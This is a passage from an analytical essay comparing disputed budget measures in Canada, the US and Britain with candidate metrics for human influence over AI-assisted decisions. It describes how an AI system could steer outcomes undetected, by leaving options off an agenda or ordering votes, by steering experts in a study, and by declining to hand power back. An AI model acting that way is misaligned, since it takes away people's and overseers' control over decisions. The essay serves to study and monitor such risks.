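The Parliamentary Budget Office could still do useful work without an agreed definition. Before the framework existed, it had said that it would keep forecasting the commonly accepted measures of capital if the government adopted its own definition. It could also use the government's categories to challenge the government's account of its priorities. In its review of Budget 2025, it found that new day-to-day measures had worsened the deficit outlook by $87.0 billion since late 2024, compared with only $38.7 billion for new capital investment.

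It could report totals that don't depend on the split. Giswold and colleagues expected deficits to total $333.3 billion over five years but federal borrowing to rise by $732.9 billion, because the government was also borrowing for loans, capital investments and defence equipment. They projected federal debt to rise from 40.8% of GDP in 2026–27 to 42.6% in 2030–31. They concluded that the two anchors had imposed "limited fiscal discipline".

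The government published its next budget on November 5, 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government spending up $331.6 billion under Carney, budget watchdog says* (2026), the PBO soon questioned the government's vow to spend less and invest more.

So the PBO could still speak out, and the finance minister's office felt obliged to answer, but the PBO could no longer judge the operating promise in a way both sides would have to accept. It could say that the government was on course to meet the anchor, but only by using a definition it had criticised, and it couldn't predict how officials would classify the next programme. The OBR had also used a rule it disliked when it forecast student loans, but ministers couldn't decide loan by loan how to apply that rule.

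### Two baselines for one American tax bill

The American dispute was about the baseline CBO uses to measure the cost of a bill. Many of the tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. Forecasters using a current-law baseline assume that temporary tax cuts will end as scheduled, while those using a current-policy baseline assume that Congress will extend them.

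Suppose that the invented country collects 400 a year in taxes and would collect 410 without a temporary tax cut that ends this December. A new bill would make that cut permanent and add another worth 2 a year. If nothing else changes, the two baselines give these results:

| | Current law | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue expected without the bill | 410 | 400 |
| Yearly revenue expected with the bill | 398 | 398 |
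| Yearly cost of the bill | 12 | 2 |
| Cost over ten years | 120 | 20 |

The government will collect 398 a year whichever baseline forecasters use. They disagree only about what would have happened without the bill.

CBO published estimates for the real bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on both baselines in June 2025. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, then asked what the part containing the tax cuts would cost under CBO's usual method. CBO's director replied in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (Swagel, 2025) that it would increase deficits by nearly $3.5 trillion over 2025–2034. He added in a footnote that the same provisions would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion on the baseline the Senate was using.

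A bill full of tax cuts could appear to reduce the deficit because one part of it cut spending by more than it cut revenue. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that, on the Senate's baseline, this part would lower spending by about $1.16 trillion and revenue by $0.86 trillion, and that the whole bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* (Dillard, 2025) reported the current-law estimate instead.

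The two estimates differ by about $3.8 trillion, both for the tax provisions alone and for the whole bill. *Senate OBBBA Deficit Denial Was Decades in the Making* (Driessen, 2025) gives the same figure for the amount that the Senate's baseline kept out of the official cost. The difference comes from assuming that Congress would extend 26 provisions of the 2017 law anyway. Both estimates were arithmetically correct, and anyone who knew the value of those extensions could convert one into the other, much as the 1967 Commission had reconciled the rival budget totals.

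### The arguments for each baseline

Supporters of the current-policy baseline can argue that a family paying the same tax rate next year as this year probably won't think it has received a tax cut. The current-law baseline also makes assumptions that go beyond current law. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* explains that it includes discretionary spending that grows with inflation, although Congress has to approve that spending each year.

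Republicans also had precedents, since the George W. Bush and Obama administrations had both used current-policy baselines in budget presentations. According to The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling*, Senate Republicans pointed out that Obama's budget office had supported using one to extend the Bush tax cuts in 2012, and that a Democratic chairman of the Budget Committee had used one for a farm bill.

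The main argument for current law is that without it some costs never appear in any estimate. Suppose the invented country's legislature first passes its tax cut for a single year, at a recorded cost of 10, and then makes it permanent, at a recorded cost of zero under current policy. Over eleven years the government gives up 110 in revenue, but the two official estimates add up to 10. Legislators could repeat this with any tax cut or spending programme. Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the Republicans' reasoning to a tenant who thinks a second year's rent is free because the lease is only an extension.

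Democrats also objected that no bill of this kind had used a current-policy baseline before. Most of the package still used a current-law baseline, and the tax section mixed the two.

A current-policy baseline could avoid the problem in principle if Congress counted every temporary tax cut as permanent when it first passed. The full cost would appear at the start, and a later extension could fairly be scored as costing nothing. Switching to current policy only at the renewal is much harder to defend. The 2025 switch scored the extensions at zero without adding the later years to the cost of the 2017 law.

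### Who could choose the baseline

CBO couldn't choose its baseline, because the law specifies how to build it. But the law also lets the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee determine which budget estimates the Senate uses. In 2025 the chairman was Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and that year's budget resolution explicitly allowed him to adjust the baseline for current tax policy. CBO then had to prepare an estimate using his baseline. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who make Congress's official revenue estimates, supplied the estimated effects of extending the 26 provisions.

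His choice affected whether the tax section complied with Senate rules. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they were using reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but limits how much a bill can add to the deficit. The tax section could add no more than $1.5 trillion over ten years and nothing after 2034. It broke both limits under current law and met both under current policy. The day after Swagel's letter, the Senate voted along party lines to uphold the use of the current-policy baseline. Without it, Republicans would have had to find savings, give the tax cuts another end date or win 60 votes.

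This makes the American standard weaker than its rules suggest. Four bodies must agree to any change in the scorekeeping guidelines, but one chairman, with the support of a majority, still decided which cost estimate would count in the Senate.

CBO's own baseline stayed the same, though, and Graham couldn't suppress the estimate based on it, which CBO published one day after the one he had requested. In August, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) told Democratic lawmakers that the enacted law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, again relative to its usual baseline. CBO could therefore still inform senators and the public. But it had to publish opposite answers to the same question on the eve of the vote, and it couldn't make the Senate apply its limits to the usual estimate.

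This case makes Premise 1 look too simple. Journalists still gave CBO's figure some weight even though the majority disputed its baseline, but the figure could not bind a majority that was able to choose another baseline. A monitor whose definitions are disputed may likewise be able to inform people but not to enforce a limit. Even an undisputed baseline might not have stopped the tax cuts, since Congress could have extended them temporarily again.

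At least one Republican also objected to the switch. In *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1*, Schweikert (2025) proposed that the House require current-law estimates for the tax section. The House passed the Senate's bill without his change.

The administration's accounts later seem to have treated the act more as the Senate did than as CBO did. Under a separate law, the White House budget office records the cost of new legislation and must order automatic spending cuts if the total increases the deficit. According to PolicyRisk's *PAYGO Report* (2026), a summary of the notice from January 2026, the administration entered the act as a saving of $1.4 trillion, and no cuts followed. The summary doesn't identify the baseline, and the notice also reset some balances to zero, so this isn't firm evidence that the current-policy method has spread. Driessen worries that politicians will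 start to order a baseline to suit each bill, which would make later cost estimates much harder to compare.

### Britain's change of debt measure

In October 2024, Britain's chancellor, Rachel Reeves, switched her debt target from a version of public sector net debt to public sector net financial liabilities, which also subtracts assets such as student loans and shareholdings.

The change gave Reeves more room to borrow for lending or for buying stakes in companies. If the invented government borrows 20 to lend to students and expects them to repay in full, its net debt rises by 20 but its net financial liabilities don't rise. Critics could reasonably say that she had picked a measure that suited her plans.

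But she picked a measure that the ONS already defined and compiled, so she couldn't count business tax credits as financial assets the way the Canadian government counted them as capital investment. If the ONS decides that students will repay less of their loans than expected, the measure gets worse whether or not the chancellor agrees.

The change disrupted the OBR's work relatively little. The OBR could no longer judge the government against the same debt target as before, so people who wanted to compare the government's record before and after the change had to look beyond the official verdict. But it could still forecast the old measure using the same definitions, so a minister and a critic could disagree about which measure was the better guide to policy and still agree on the figures for both.

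The choice of targets remains open to argument. *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by MPs on the Treasury Committee, discusses how hard it should be to change the fiscal rules. Making them harder to change would make it more difficult for a chancellor to switch measures when a target became inconvenient, but also more difficult to replace a badly chosen target.

Britain could let its chancellor make this choice without giving her control of the figures because the ONS had already defined several measures. No statistical office publishes a comparable set for human influence. A minister who set a target for human influence now would also have to define it, as the Canadian government did for capital investment, and a monitor would have no earlier measure to use instead.

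## What human influence could mean as a measured quantity

A minister who wanted a target for human influence could choose from several definitions, which can give very different results. Suppose the invented country's benefits office receives 1,000 applications for housing support. An AI system drafts a decision on each one, and an officer reviews the drafts. She changes 20 of them and signs all 1,000. In a separate test, her managers give her 50 drafts that contain deliberate errors, and she catches 5. Since the office introduced the system, the share of correct decisions has risen from 92 to 97 per cent.

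| What "human influence" might mean | What a compiler could count | Result at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| The share of decisions that people take or sign | Signatures | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| The power to change outcomes | Drafts changed; planted errors caught | 20 of 1,000; 5 of 50 |
| Control of the options offered | Drafts that a person wrote | 0 of 1,000 |
| Understanding of what the system does | Correct predictions of the system's decisions | Not tested |
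| People's own sense of influence | Answers to a survey | Not asked |
| Outcomes that serve human interests | Correct decisions | Up from 92 to 97 per cent |

The signatures suggest that people control the office completely, but the changes and caught errors suggest that their influence is slight. The correct decisions suggest that things have improved. All of these figures are accurate. According to premise 3, human influence has no shared standard, and any of the six definitions could be a starting point for one.

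### Decisions that people take or sign

The simplest measure is the share of decisions that a person took or signed. An office can compile it easily from its records. But once an AI system does the drafting, a person can sign a decision without having taken it. The benefits office scores 100 per cent if the compiler counts signatures and zero if they count first drafts written by a person.

Google's figures for its own programming show a similar spread. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The figure had been 50 per cent the previous autumn. In October Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reported that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google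 Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

The human share of this work is about 25 per cent if only writing code counts, about 88 per cent if steering counts too, and close to 100 per cent if approval is enough. The figures come from different months and may cover different code, but they are compatible, because an engineer can tell an AI system what to build, let it write all the code and then approve the result.

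Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development but that humans remain involved. How reassuring the 88 per cent figure is depends on what "steer" means. If it means correcting the AI's design, people still have a lot of influence over most changes. If a one-line request counts as steering, the figure could stay at 88 per cent for years while engineers understood less and less of the code.

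Google DeepMind chose this definition, counted the changes and published the result, which is about its own work. In public finance, separate bodies do those jobs. The figure may still be right, but to apply a stricter definition, a critic would need the company's records, just as Canada's PBO needed an itemised budget to recalculate capital investment.

Surveys have the same problem. EconoTimes also reports a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" could include code that a person mostly wrote, so the figure can't be compared directly with Google's 75 per cent.

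### The power to change an outcome

A person has power over a decision if it would come out differently whenever she wanted it to. She exercises that power if the decision does come out differently because of her. If unused power counts as control, as it does in the EU's accounting rules, the officer controls all 1,000 decisions because she can change any draft, even though she exercised that power only 20 times.

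In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the US research organisation, suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. He is mainly interested in the trends, because thousands of sensible decisions to delegate could together leave no person really deciding anything.

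A falling override rate is hard to interpret on its own. The officer may change only 20 drafts because she has stopped reading them, or because the drafts are good. The planted errors help to separate these explanations, since her managers know which drafts are wrong. She caught 10 per cent of the 50 planted errors. With so small a test, her true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 22 per cent, but even at 22 per cent she would miss most errors.

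Her managers can also estimate how much she contributes to the office's accuracy. At 97 per cent, 30 of the 1,000 final decisions are still wrong. If none of her changes did any harm and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the AI's drafts would have contained about 33 errors, and she would have corrected about 3 of them. The rest of her 20 changes would have made no difference to whether a decision was correct. Without her, the office would have been right about 96.7 per cent of the time. If real errors are easier to spot than planted ones, she contributes more, but at most two percentage points, because she changed only 20 of the 1,000 decisions.

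Planted errors work only where there is a right answer. For judgement calls, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used coin flips instead in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the study of what causes what, used an AI agent to analyse data and recommend a policy. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time.

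If the agent had made no difference, they would have chosen its option about half the time. Its opinions were picked at random, so existing agreement alone can't explain why they sided with it so often. The benefits office could run the same kind of test on borderline applications by varying which defensible decision the AI recommends and checking how often the officer follows it. This would measure only the AI's effect on her. The office would need a separate test to find out whether she could still do the work without it.

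### Counting the groups that can decide

Most important decisions involve more than one person. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyze such decisions using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Their starting point is the lack of widely accepted metrics for tracking how AI erodes human decision-making.

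Their model uses decisive coalitions, which are sets of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they all agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive on losing any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or how the power to decide is spread among the possible groups
- the size of the minimal coalitions
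- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human

Take a board with five seats that decides by majority vote. Any three members who agree can settle a question, so there are 16 decisive coalitions: ten of three members, five of four and one of all five. Only the ten groups of three are minimal. If AI systems take over some of the seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, but their composition changes:

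| Seats held by AI | All three members human | Two human | One human | None human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

With two AI seats, the three people can still pass anything if they all agree, and nothing can pass without at least one of them. With three AI seats, the AI systems can pass anything without a human vote, and the people need at least one AI vote to pass anything. Each step replaced one person, but the last mattered far more than the others. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track the composition of coalitions over time because no single change may look catastrophic.

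They think AI can reduce human influence by three routes. The first is replacing people with AI members, which they call AI enfranchisement. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the board shrinks from five people to three because software has taken over part of its work, the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two and their number falls from ten to three, although every member is still human. The third is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide.

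Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as democratic government and military operations. The exact wording would matter a great deal, because the board could have two AI seats if the rule required a person in every decisive coalition, but only one if it required people to be the majority in every minimal coalition.

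Both rules count seats, regardless of how their holders vote. Suppose each of the five board members votes yes or no at random. If they all vote independently, each gets the result they voted for about 69 per cent of the time. If two members are copies of the same AI system that always vote alike, the pair gets the result it voted for 87.5 per cent of the time, and each person only 62.5 per cent. The table is the same in both cases. It would also be the same if one of the people followed an AI adviser's recommendation in every vote, because she would still hold a human seat.

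The model's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux think a monitor could measure distance from this state. But an AI system that decided everything would be such a coalition, and so would a human dictator or five people who all had to agree. A monitor would therefore also have to report who belonged to the coalition.

The existence of a single coalition also doesn't explain why people couldn't undo it. Boudreaux, writing for RAND, gives three possible reasons: the AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These are predictions, and they need their own evidence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The benefits office could turn its AI off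 for a day and see how many applications the staff handled correctly.

### When AI chooses the options

Suppose people hold all five seats on the board again, but an AI system draws up the list of proposals they vote on. Any three members can still choose between any two proposals on the list, so the ten minimal coalitions are all human and the board appears to have full control.

Whether the coalition model shows a change depends on which options the analyst includes. Suppose the AI leaves out a proposal to build a hospital. Three members who want the hospital can't adopt it unless the AI lists it, because nobody can vote for a proposal that isn't on the list. The proposal therefore has ten minimal coalitions of four, each made up of the AI and three people. Because the AI belongs to all ten, it can block the hospital alone, though it still needs three members to adopt it.

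An analyst could therefore detect agenda control by checking the size and composition of the coalitions, but only if they knew about the hospital. Boudreaux tells RAND that this route would be "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. A monitor would need records of the rejected proposals, or a second list drawn up independently by other people to compare with the AI's.

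An AI system can sometimes control the result even if it leaves nothing out. Suppose the board has money for one of three projects, a road, a library or a tax cut, and its members rank them as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Road | Library | Tax cut |
| Two | Library | Tax cut | Road |
| One | Tax cut | Road | Library |

In pairwise votes, the road beats the library by three votes to two, the library beats the tax cut by four to one, and the tax cut beats the road by three to two. If the board votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining option, the order of the votes determines which option wins. An AI system that favours the road schedules the library against the tax cut first, so the library wins that vote and then loses to the road. By starting with a different pair, the AI could make the library or the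 tax cut win instead.

This works only if the members have such circular preferences and vote for the project they honestly prefer. The AI can then pick the winner even though the members see every option and cast every vote, and any three of them can still decide between any two projects. Recording which options the AI excluded would not reveal this. The monitor would also have to ask who set the order and whether another order would have given a different result.

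Options also arise at different levels. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes between carrying out a task that someone else has specified, designing an approach to a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. In housing support, these correspond roughly to drafting a decision, designing the procedure for reviewing applications, and deciding that the country should subsidise housing at all. The officer writes no first drafts, but if elected legislators wrote the eligibility rules, people still control much of what the AI can recommend. A monitor needs to examine the legislation to see this control, and the drafts to see whether the system has started to interpret the rules in its own way.

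### Understanding and the eight buttons

The officer might have every formal power and still not understand the AI well enough to use it. A monitor could define understanding as the ability to predict what a system will do. For example, the managers could take an old application, change the applicant's rent or income, and ask the officer what the AI will now recommend. A simple measure would be her share of correct predictions compared with the share she would get by guessing.

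Such a test does not measure influence. A tenant can predict a landlord's decisions perfectly without being able to change any of them. But the power to change a decision is of little use without some understanding, as a measure from information theory shows.

The measure is known as empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to describe how much control an agent, such as a robot or an animal, has over what it will later observe. In symbols:

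empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action and S is the state it observes afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the action helps to predict the state. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among the available actions, because the measure describes what the agent could do rather than what it does. When each action reliably leads to a different state, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

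If a remote control has eight buttons and each button always produces its own distinct result, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If each result were shared by two buttons, only four results would be possible and empowerment would fall to 2 bits. If none of the buttons worked, it would be zero. So far the measure suits an office monitoring human influence, because buttons that make no difference don't add to it.

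Without the labels, each button still produces its own result, so empowerment is still 3 bits. A person can still change what happens, but her first press has only a one in eight chance of producing the result she wants, no better than if the device had pressed a button at random.

An analyst could fix the measure by calculating it from what the person pressing the buttons knows. Before she presses anything, she considers all eight results equally likely whichever button she chooses, so she can't predict the result from her choice and her empowerment is 0 bits. Adding correct labels would raise it to 3 bits without changing the device. She could also learn what the buttons do by trying each one once, if the results were harmless and easy to reverse, but a country can't test eight tax systems that way.

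Both versions treat all results as equally important. A person who can choose among eight ringtones has the same 3 bits as one who can choose among eight tax systems. The officer's power to accept or reject a draft is 1 bit per application, whether she reads the draft carefully or clicks without looking. A standard based on empowerment would therefore need more rules about which results count, how much each one matters and what the person has to know.

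### People's own sense of influence

Asking people how much influence they have avoids some of these difficulties, because they can define influence however they like. But the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues suggests that their answers can be unreliable evidence of who settled a decision.

After the task, the specialists recalled most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet when they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. In an exploratory analysis, the positions assigned to the agent alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

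The specialists may still have been right to call the recommendation their own. Both options were defensible, and the agent argued honestly. A doctor whose colleague talks her into a treatment would normally still consider the decision hers, and a specialist may have accepted the agent's case on its merits. In the trial, though, a different coin flip would often have led the same kind of person to the opposite choice. This will worry people who think influence means determining a decision more than those who think it means endorsing one.

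The trial was also small and covered only one type of analysis. The agent's effect was clearest on the analytical decisions. When it leaned towards one final recommendation, its effect on that recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. The 86 per cent figure therefore can't be taken as the rate at which workers in general follow AI advice.

Surveys of people's sense of influence could still be useful to a monitor. People who feel powerless may stop voting or complaining, which would reduce their actual influence. A survey would be especially informative alongside a test like this one, because the two together could show a growing gap between how much people felt they had decided and how much they actually had, which would be worth reporting. On its own, a survey could show steady confidence while people handed over more and more decisions.

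### Outcomes that serve human interests

An applicant who needs housing support may not care who drafted the decision. The rise from 92 to 97 per cent is good news for her, since it means 50 more correct decisions in every 1,000. A monitor could define human influence as the degree to which an institution produces what people want or need, and the office has improved by that definition.

Under this definition, human influence can rise while people do less. If removing the officer raised accuracy to 98 per cent, human influence would increase again, even though no person was left in the process. Many people would call that good service rather than influence, although they might be happy to accept it.

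The office's accuracy figure also measures decisions only against the existing eligibility rules, which people wrote. To test whether people still direct the system, legislators could raise the income limit and measure how quickly and completely the decisions changed. An office with 97 per cent accuracy under last year's rules might respond slowly to new ones, or its AI might apply them in ways the legislators hadn't intended.

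Outcomes may also be a poor early warning that people are losing influence. If institutions stopped needing human work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, services might stay good for some time out of habit or because nobody yet had a reason to cut them. By the time outcomes got worse, people might have lost the means to correct them, though this is a hypothesis.

### Metrics without a reference point

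Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of human labour and other capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by AI. For politics, they suggest AI's role in making policy, how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it.

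These metrics draw on several of the six definitions. The fraction of corporate decisions measures who decides, the complexity of legislation concerns understanding, and the test of democratic mechanisms concerns the power to change outcomes. Other metrics mostly measure how much people use AI. AI's share of GDP could rise because people lost control of the economy, or because they successfully told AI systems to produce more of what they wanted. Similarly, a programmer who lets AI write all her code may be losing control of her work or building things she could not have built alone.

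To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs something to compare the metric with. At the benefits office, the managers know the right answers where they planted errors. In the trial of specialists, the researchers know how each coin landed. Statisticians can check a deficit against the change in what the government owes and owns. Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is no such comparison for many of the systems they worry about. For example, nobody can observe how the country's culture would have developed without AI, or which laws its legislators would have passed unaided.

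The metrics are still useful without a reference point. If AI-made content rose from 10 to 70 per cent of what people watched, that would be important to know, and two researchers using the same definition could agree on it. But they couldn't work out from the figure whether people had lost influence, or how much.

Premise 3 is therefore true, though vagueness is only part of the reason. The other part is that governments, AI companies and their critics don't all use the same definition. RAND's coalitions and the 3 bits of the remote control have exact definitions, and a committee could write equally exact ones for signatures or planted errors. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

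The candidate measures would also be harder to reconcile than the American budget totals of the 1960s, because they come from different records. At the benefits office, the 100 per cent comes from a log of signatures, the 10 per cent from a special test and the 97 per cent from later checks on the decisions. A minister could quote the figure for signatures while a critic quoted the one for missed errors, and no formula would convert one into the other.

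## Whether disagreement about influence differs in kind from disagreement about deficits

A government and its critics could still agree to use one measure of human influence, even though no formula connects it with the others. According to premise 4, nobody can expect such an agreement soon, because the disagreement is about values. Some philosophers and political theorists hold that people will never agree on the meaning of certain terms, such as "democracy" and "power". If "human influence" is one of these terms and "deficit" isn't, premise 4 has good support. But the economists Jerry Green and Laurence Kotlikoff argue that "deficit" has no fixed meaning either. A standard for measuring it has nonetheless existed for decades.

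### Disputes that no evidence can end

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) compares two arguments about a picture. If two people disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera, they mean the same thing by "oils", and a chemist could settle the matter. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may agree on every fact about it and still disagree about what "work of art" means. Gallie called a concept essentially contested if its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about what that use is.

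To show how this could happen, Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin. The champions are whichever team plays best, but each team's supporters rank these skills differently and so consider their own side the champions. A brilliant display of fast bowling can win over someone who is undecided and impress people who still favor another team. Gallie therefore thought such disputes could be rational even though no argument would end them.

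He gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. The word gives credit for a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All sides trace the concept back to an example or tradition that they respect.
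7. Their competition plausibly helps to keep that achievement alive or to develop it.

The first five conditions define the concept. Gallie added the other two to rule out confusion, in which people use one word for two things and could stop arguing if they used two words. He thought democracy came close to meeting all seven. Some people give priority to the majority's power to choose and remove governments, others to equal access to office or continuous participation, and all of them claim the same tradition of revolts and reforms.

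Human influence meets only some of these conditions. It has several parts, people rank them differently, and AI will keep changing what it involves. But influence isn't always an achievement, since the benefits officer would also have influence if she turned correct drafts into wrong ones, and the few people who use the phrase don't share an obvious tradition. Part of the disagreement may therefore be confusion. Some of the argument about whether signatures or caught errors are "really" influence might end if people gave them different names.

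The idea of a balanced budget, on the other hand, meets more of Gallie's conditions than one might expect. Politicians use the phrase as praise. Whether a budget balances depends on trust funds, loans and timing, which people rank differently, and governments keep inventing arrangements that no manual covers. In 1965 American senators used rival totals to attack and defend the same budget. Someone applying Gallie's test that year could easily have predicted that Washington would never agree on how to measure a deficit.

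People can agree on a figure related to a concept even when the concept itself is truly contested. In Gallie's example of a championship, all the supporters can acknowledge that one team currently has the largest following, which makes it the "effective champions", and still deny that it deserves the title. Gallie did not think anyone could establish one correct use of "democracy", but Britain's official measures of debt don't depend on a single correct definition of debt either.

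### Winning votes, setting agendas and shaping wants

Power is closer to influence than art or democracy is. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, whose central essay dates from 1974, argues that power is essentially contested in Gallie's sense. All talk of power starts from the idea that one person affects another. But people affect each other all the time, so a definition has to specify which effects are significant, and Lukes thinks this always involves a value judgement.

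He distinguishes three views of power, each of which takes in more than the one before. Suppose that a factory pollutes a town and its owner wants no limits on smoke:

- On the one-dimensional view, the owner has power if the council votes on a limit and he gets his way.
- On the two-dimensional view, he also has power if he can keep the proposal from reaching a vote.
- On the three-dimensional view, he has power even if nobody wants a limit, provided that he has led the residents to see smoke as natural or as a sign of prosperity.

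RAND's treatment of agenda control belongs to the second view. The third view is harder for a monitor of human influence to handle, because if AI systems shaped what people wanted and then supplied it, surveys would show satisfied people and good outcomes, and every vote could go the way voters wanted.

To detect this, a researcher would need some idea of what people would have wanted otherwise. The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that an analyst who can assign "real" interests to people can dismiss anyone who disagrees with him as deluded. Lukes answered that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. In the smoky town, for example, a researcher could check whether residents of similar towns without a dominant factory asked for limits. Lukes therefore holds both that the definition of power depends on values and that people can still investigate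 power empirically, two positions that premise 4 treats as incompatible.

Other definitions lead to different conclusions. The philosopher Hannah Arendt defined power as the ability of people to act together, and so described tyranny as the least powerful form of government. The sociologist Talcott Parsons tied power to legitimate decisions that serve collective goals. Lukes objected that both definitions obscure coercion. His own definition held that people exercise power over others when they affect them contrary to their interests. He later found fault with it, writing that power is a capacity that its holder may never use and that it can also serve other people's interests. An AI system that ran a country exactly as its people wished would exercise no power over them under his old definition, but could have a great deal under the new one.

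Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, thinks even Lukes didn't go far enough. He treats power as a family of related concepts, including "power over", "power to", empowerment and domination, which share no single feature. If human influence is like this too, a search for a single true definition will fail, but researchers could still define each concept in the family.

### Who ran Atlanta and New Haven

Researchers who tried to measure power in American cities got very different answers. In a study of Atlanta published in 1953, the sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-informed professionals and the supposedly powerful who the city's most powerful people were. He concluded that a small group of business leaders dominated the city.

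The political scientist Robert Dahl distrusted reputation as a measure of influence, so he studied decisions. For *Who Governs?* (1961), his book on New Haven, Connecticut, he traced decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He recorded whose proposals had succeeded, whose had failed and who had vetoed other people's. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. He found that no single group dominated all three areas.

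An official at New Haven's redevelopment agency told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing happened in town without the support of the First New Haven National Bank. Hunter would have treated this as central evidence of the bank's power, while Dahl would have considered it an opinion and wanted to see the bank win a disputed decision. *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, a critique by Domhoff, a sociologist on Hunter's side of the argument, includes the interview.

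Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that researchers had overlooked issues that never came up for decision. They called the practice of limiting politics to safe issues "nondecision-making". They also thought that researchers using Dahl's kind of study could prejudge the answer. If everyone who takes part in a decision has some power, just as a farmer who sells 0.001 per cent of the country's wheat has a tiny effect on its price, researchers will always find that power is widely spread.

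Their own proposal was hard to carry out, because a suppressed demand may leave no trace. They suggested looking for grievances, including ones that had never entered politics. They conceded that where nobody has a grievance, a researcher can't tell a real consensus from an imposed one. In a 1975 reply, *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam accepted that they had identified areas researchers might be neglecting, but argued that an ordinary analysis of decisions could cover those areas.

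*Interdisciplinary Variations in the Perception of Power* (Dickens, Lacy and colleagues, 1976) reports the sociologist Michael Aiken's comparison of 57 city studies. Studies that relied only on reputations were more likely to find power concentrated at the top. The correlation was 0.38, which means that the choice of method statistically accounts for about a seventh of the variation in findings. Some of that may be coincidental, because researchers who used different methods also studied different cities. The paper cites one scholar who thought the findings were an "artifact of method" and another who denied that method and findings were related.

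A better test is to use several methods in the same city. Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* reports that later researchers studied Atlanta through both reputations and decisions and confirmed Hunter's findings there. A 1963 study of Dallas used both methods and also looked at who held the top positions, and all three led to the same conclusion. Domhoff is a party to the dispute, and Dahl's supporters replied that southern cities were unusual. But if the choice of method determined the finding, the methods shouldn't have agreed in any city. Lukes also thought that Dahl's approach would find an elite where one kept winning the decisions.

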